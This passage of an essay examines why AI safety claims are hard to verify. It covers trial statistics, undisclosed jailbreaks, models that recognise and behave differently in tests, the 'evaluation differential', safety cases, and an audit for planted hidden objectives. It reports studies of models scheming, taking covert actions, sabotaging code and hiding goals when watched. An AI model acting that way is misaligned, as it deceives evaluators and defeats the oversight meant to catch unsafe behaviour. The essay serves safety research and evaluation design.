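p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A model that fails once in 150 cases on average would still have a 13% chance of passing all 300.

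The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%. Clean answers to 300 questions about tax advice also give no limit on how often a model will sabotage code.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses modern commercial aviation to show how far AI is from a mature safety record. Aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and showing a rate that low from failure-free trials alone would take 48 million trials. Aviation can also track one outcome, whether people landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as there are uses for intelligence, and each would need its own trials. Airlines also had time to improve, with deaths per kilometre travelled falling about a hundredfold over 50 years.

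### Rivals who publish and attackers who don't

When researchers found a faster way to simulate Google's 2019 circuit, they published it, because beating Google was good for their careers. The public record therefore gave a fair idea of how well the claim was holding up. But someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards may want to use it, and publishing it would help the developer block it. If nobody reports an attack, there may be none, or whoever found one may be keeping it secret.

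Cryptography has always had this problem, since intelligence agencies don't announce which codes they can break. People still have good reason to prefer a cipher that has withstood 20 years of public attacks by experts over one that nobody has examined. AI developers could similarly report that 50 skilled people with a stated kind of access each spent 100 hours trying to break a safeguard and failed, rather than just saying that it resists attack. Readers would then know how much effort the safeguard had withstood, and could discount the claim if they think real attackers would try harder.

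Developers can also pay people to disclose flaws in models. As part of its work on scheming, OpenAI announced a public contest with $500,000 for those who find them. A prize only attracts people who value it more than what they could gain by staying silent, so it will work better on hobbyists than on criminals or governments.

### Models that recognise tests

A plasma doesn't behave better because someone is measuring it. Language models sometimes do, and this is the most serious difference of the five.

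In the work with Apollo, OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare serious failures remained. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they inserted such thoughts.

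Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore occur only under observation. Consistent with this, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the effect was smaller.

The models in that study are now old, and the later evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such thoughts in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked afterwards whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the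 time, but the share of cases in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the unprompted mentions would therefore have led to the conclusion that the problem was shrinking.

Researchers can also examine models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity alone to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this internal signal grows steadily with size across 15 models. Neither result shows that tests are misleading, because a model's internal activity can differ between tests and ordinary use without changing its behavior. But they suggest that larger models will have more opportunity to behave differently in tests.

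Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out what this does to safety claims. They define the differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in tests and P_D is how often it occurs in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false, although the test seemed to confirm it. A claim that the model can do something is safer, because a success in a test is still a success.

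The −20 points are an assumption for this example, and a real differential is hard to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over test-like and ordinary situations can't reveal it, because a model that misbehaves half the time in both settings gets the same average as one that always misbehaves in one and never in the other. Typical safety tests are even less suited to measuring the differential, since they usually include no ordinary use.

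Quantum computing offers a partial parallel. Hangleiter distinguishes a physicist, who assumes that nature isn't trying to fool anyone, from a cryptographer, who worries that somebody is selling a fake quantum computer. He wants future experiments to satisfy the cryptographer too, by setting challenges only a real quantum computer could answer. This approach works for abilities, because faking the answer would take the ability itself, but not for good behaviour, because a badly behaved model can behave well for as long as a test lasts.

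One reply is to make tests harder to recognise. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that the smaller models they studied recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while larger ones reasoned about the situation. Changing the format may therefore stop working as models improve. When Singh and Chaudhary combined format changes with adjustments to the models' internal activity, behaviour changed on about 71% of 200 prompts that the models had readily recognised as tests. All their models were small by current standards.

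Aaronson replies that deception should develop gradually, like other abilities, so people will see clumsy attempts long before skilled ones. OpenAI did catch such attempts in 2025. But if models stop mentioning that they recognise tests while getting better at recognising them, as Opus did, researchers may not have long to learn from clumsy attempts.

### Models that change after the test

A finished fusion shot can't change, but an AI company may test a model in spring and by autumn sell a version with more training, new tools and different software. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat behaviour as depending on the model, the surrounding software and the context, so a change in any of them can make an old result irrelevant. Training unrelated to safety can matter too. OpenAI found that ordinary capabilities training also made its models more aware of being tested.

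A safety milestone should therefore name the exact model version and software, and lapse when either changes. This is less of a burden than it sounds, because a company can store an exact copy of a model and let outsiders repeat a test thousands of times, whereas Livermore's engineers couldn't make a second capsule as good as the one from August 2021.

### Safety cases

No single test can deal with all these differences, which is a reason to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long had to write them. A developer who wants to let a model work on its own code might argue that the model lacks the skill to sabotage the code unnoticed, that monitoring would catch most attempts, and that the model attempted no sabotage in tests that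 planted opportunities for it. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts that safety will come from such overlapping defences rather than one brilliant idea.

If each of three safeguards misses one problem in ten and they fail independently, together they miss one in a thousand, but if the same weakness defeats all three, they still miss one in ten. Livermore's nine tests of ignition overlapped, so they were not fully independent either, though the effect was mild.

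Physicists also argue from combined evidence. Hangleiter compares the case for quantum advantage to the discovery of the Higgs boson. He writes that "something conspiratorial must happen" for the indirect estimates of fidelity to agree by coincidence. This argument is strong for a chip but weaker for a model that may recognise tests, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects a likely test would make many separate tests agree. A good safety case therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as limits on what it can access, or a method of reading its internal activity that researchers have tested on models with known flaws.

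### A rewritten milestone

Suppose a laboratory announces, "We can detect hidden objectives in models." "Can" might mean it succeeded once. "Detect" might mean identifying the objective or only suspecting that there is one. "Models" might mean one small model that the laboratory built itself.

Researchers already train models to have a known hidden objective and see whether others can find it, which offers a way to test the claim. Here, a hidden objective could be a goal that a model pursues in certain situations and denies when asked. The milestone might then look like this.

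| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Quantity | How often the audit team fails to name a planted objective, and how often it reports one in a normal model |
| System boundary and comparator | The team gets full access to each model for 40 hours, but not to its training data. A second team gets the same time but can only talk to the models |
| Threshold | No misses in 30 altered models and no false alarms in 30 normal ones, while the second team misses at least 10 |
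| Evidence accepted | The team fixes its method beforehand. Five outside groups each build six altered models in their own way. "Can't tell" counts as an error, and the organisers publish every result |
| Who decides | An independent institute that holds the answers and marks the reports |

The second team is included to show that the objectives were hard to find. Counting "can't tell" as an error prevents the audit team from improving its score through post-selection, as some logical-qubit experiments did. The work is feasible, since 60 models at 40 hours each take 2,400 hours, a little over a year for one person.

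Thirty models without a miss would support a miss rate below about 10%, while supporting a rate below 1% would take 300. Requiring no misses is also harsh, because a method that misses only 2% of objectives would fail the 30-model test nearly half the time. Allowing one miss would be fairer, but the organisers would then need 46 altered models to support the same 10% limit.

Even a clean result would be weaker evidence about new kinds of hidden objective. The 30 models come from only five groups. If a method that works on one of a group's models tends to work on all six, there are effectively five trials, and the failure rate on a sixth group's models could be as high as 45%. The test also cannot cover objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training, because nobody has an answer key for those.
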